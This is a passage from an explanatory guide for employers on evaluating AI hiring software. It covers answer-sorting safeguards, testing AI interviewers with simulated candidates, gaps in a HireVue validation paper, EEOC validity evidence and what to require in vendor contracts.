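| Sorting plus quotation check | 195 (90.28%) | 8 (4.10%) | 21 |
| Sorting plus both safeguards | 184 (85.19%) | 7 (3.80%) | 32 |

The full system, with its safeguards, wasn't clearly better than plain scoring. It decided 184 answers, 30 more than plain scoring, but made four more decisions that disagreed with the reference. An employer with plenty of recruiters might prefer plain scoring, while one with very few might accept the extra disagreements. Alsayed didn't test plain scoring with looser limits, so it might have matched the full system if it had decided as many answers.

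Only 6 of 648 judgments failed the quotation check. Most of the disagreements involved answers written to leave out necessary information. When the software only sorted the evidence, these answers accounted for seven of the nine disagreements, including all six cases in which it advanced someone and the reference didn't. An employer's own test set should therefore include many incomplete answers.

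The reference decisions also came mostly from AI models in the same family as those that wrote the answers, so disagreeing with a reference decision isn't necessarily a mistake. In a real hiring process, deferring a decision helps only if someone follows up, for example by asking the candidate about the missing information.

### Test the AI interviewer with simulated candidates

Tests that start from a finished transcript can't show what a candidate would have said if the AI interviewer had asked a better question. To test the questions, an employer can have a language model play the candidates, as Stuart and colleagues did, but it's hard to know whether real people would behave the same way.

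In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked this for research interviews. They gave each simulated participant 200 invented memories and a low, medium or high level of each of six traits, including memory, talkativeness and willingness to share sensitive information. Five AI interviewers each questioned 30 simulated participants on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and the use of AI at work. The researchers then repeated all 15 studies with a total of 450 real people.

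They compared the two sets of interviews on 12 measures, such as the number of unclear questions and the share of planned topics covered. The correlation averaged 0.86, but was lower for participants' comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67). Simulated participants tended to say when a question made them uncomfortable, while real ones often kept going and complained in the survey afterward.

The simulations also exposed a fault that occurred with real people. One AI interviewer kept repeating questions when it didn't get a full enough answer, and a participant told it, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question." Before launch, an employer could test the interviewer on 30 simulated candidates, count repeated questions and skipped topics, and check whether quiet candidates get as many useful follow-ups as talkative ones.

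The participants in this study weren't competing for a job, so they had less reason to exaggerate. The researchers also left out hostile participants and people with mental or physical impairments. An employer still needs real testers, including people with disabilities, to find out whether the software interrupts someone who stutters.

### What a vendor's validation report leaves out

Liff and colleagues' paper is unusually detailed for a vendor's report. Four of its five authors worked for HireVue. The paper uses real applicants and job results from five employers, and it doesn't apply a correction that might have raised the 0.24. But it has no human ratings of the interviews at those employers, so it can't show whether a recruiter would have predicted performance better. The figure it uses for comparison, an average of 0.32 for human-rated structured interviews, comes from other studies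 of other people. The full set of questions is proprietary. The paper covers 15 competencies, and HireVue now has models for 19.

A vendor's documents may also give different accounts of its raters. HireVue's help page *The science behind AI scored* describes teams of psychologists who rated each interview alone and then compared notes to reach a consensus. In Liff and colleagues' paper, the raters were 30 recruits with little experience of rating interviews, who received training and didn't discuss their ratings. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the product, so an employer should ask which applies to the one it is buying. The help page also says that HireVue tested whether the software could replicate human raters "at an extremely precise level", but that phrase overstates a correlation of 0.66.

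*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) lists three kinds of validity evidence that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accepts, and an employer can ask which of them a report contains. Criterion evidence shows that scores correlate with job performance. Content evidence shows that the test resembles the job. Construct evidence shows that the test measures a quality the job requires, and agreement with human raters is at best evidence of this kind.

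### What to put in the contract

An employer has the most influence over a vendor before it signs. The contract should give it:

- the name and dated version of every model that affects a score, including the transcription software, and enough notice of changes to test the new version first
- a way to score test answers and old transcripts again without creating real applications
- the scoring instructions, rubric and weights, or access for an independent tester if the vendor keeps them secret
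- a copy of every recording, score and written reason, and of each transcript exactly as the software scored it, for as long as privacy law allows
- help with answering candidates' requests for their data, correcting transcripts and scoring them again.

If the vendor won't provide a way to score test answers, the employer can apply repeatedly for an invented job, as Privacy International did. This is slow, and it doesn't separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the follow-up questions.
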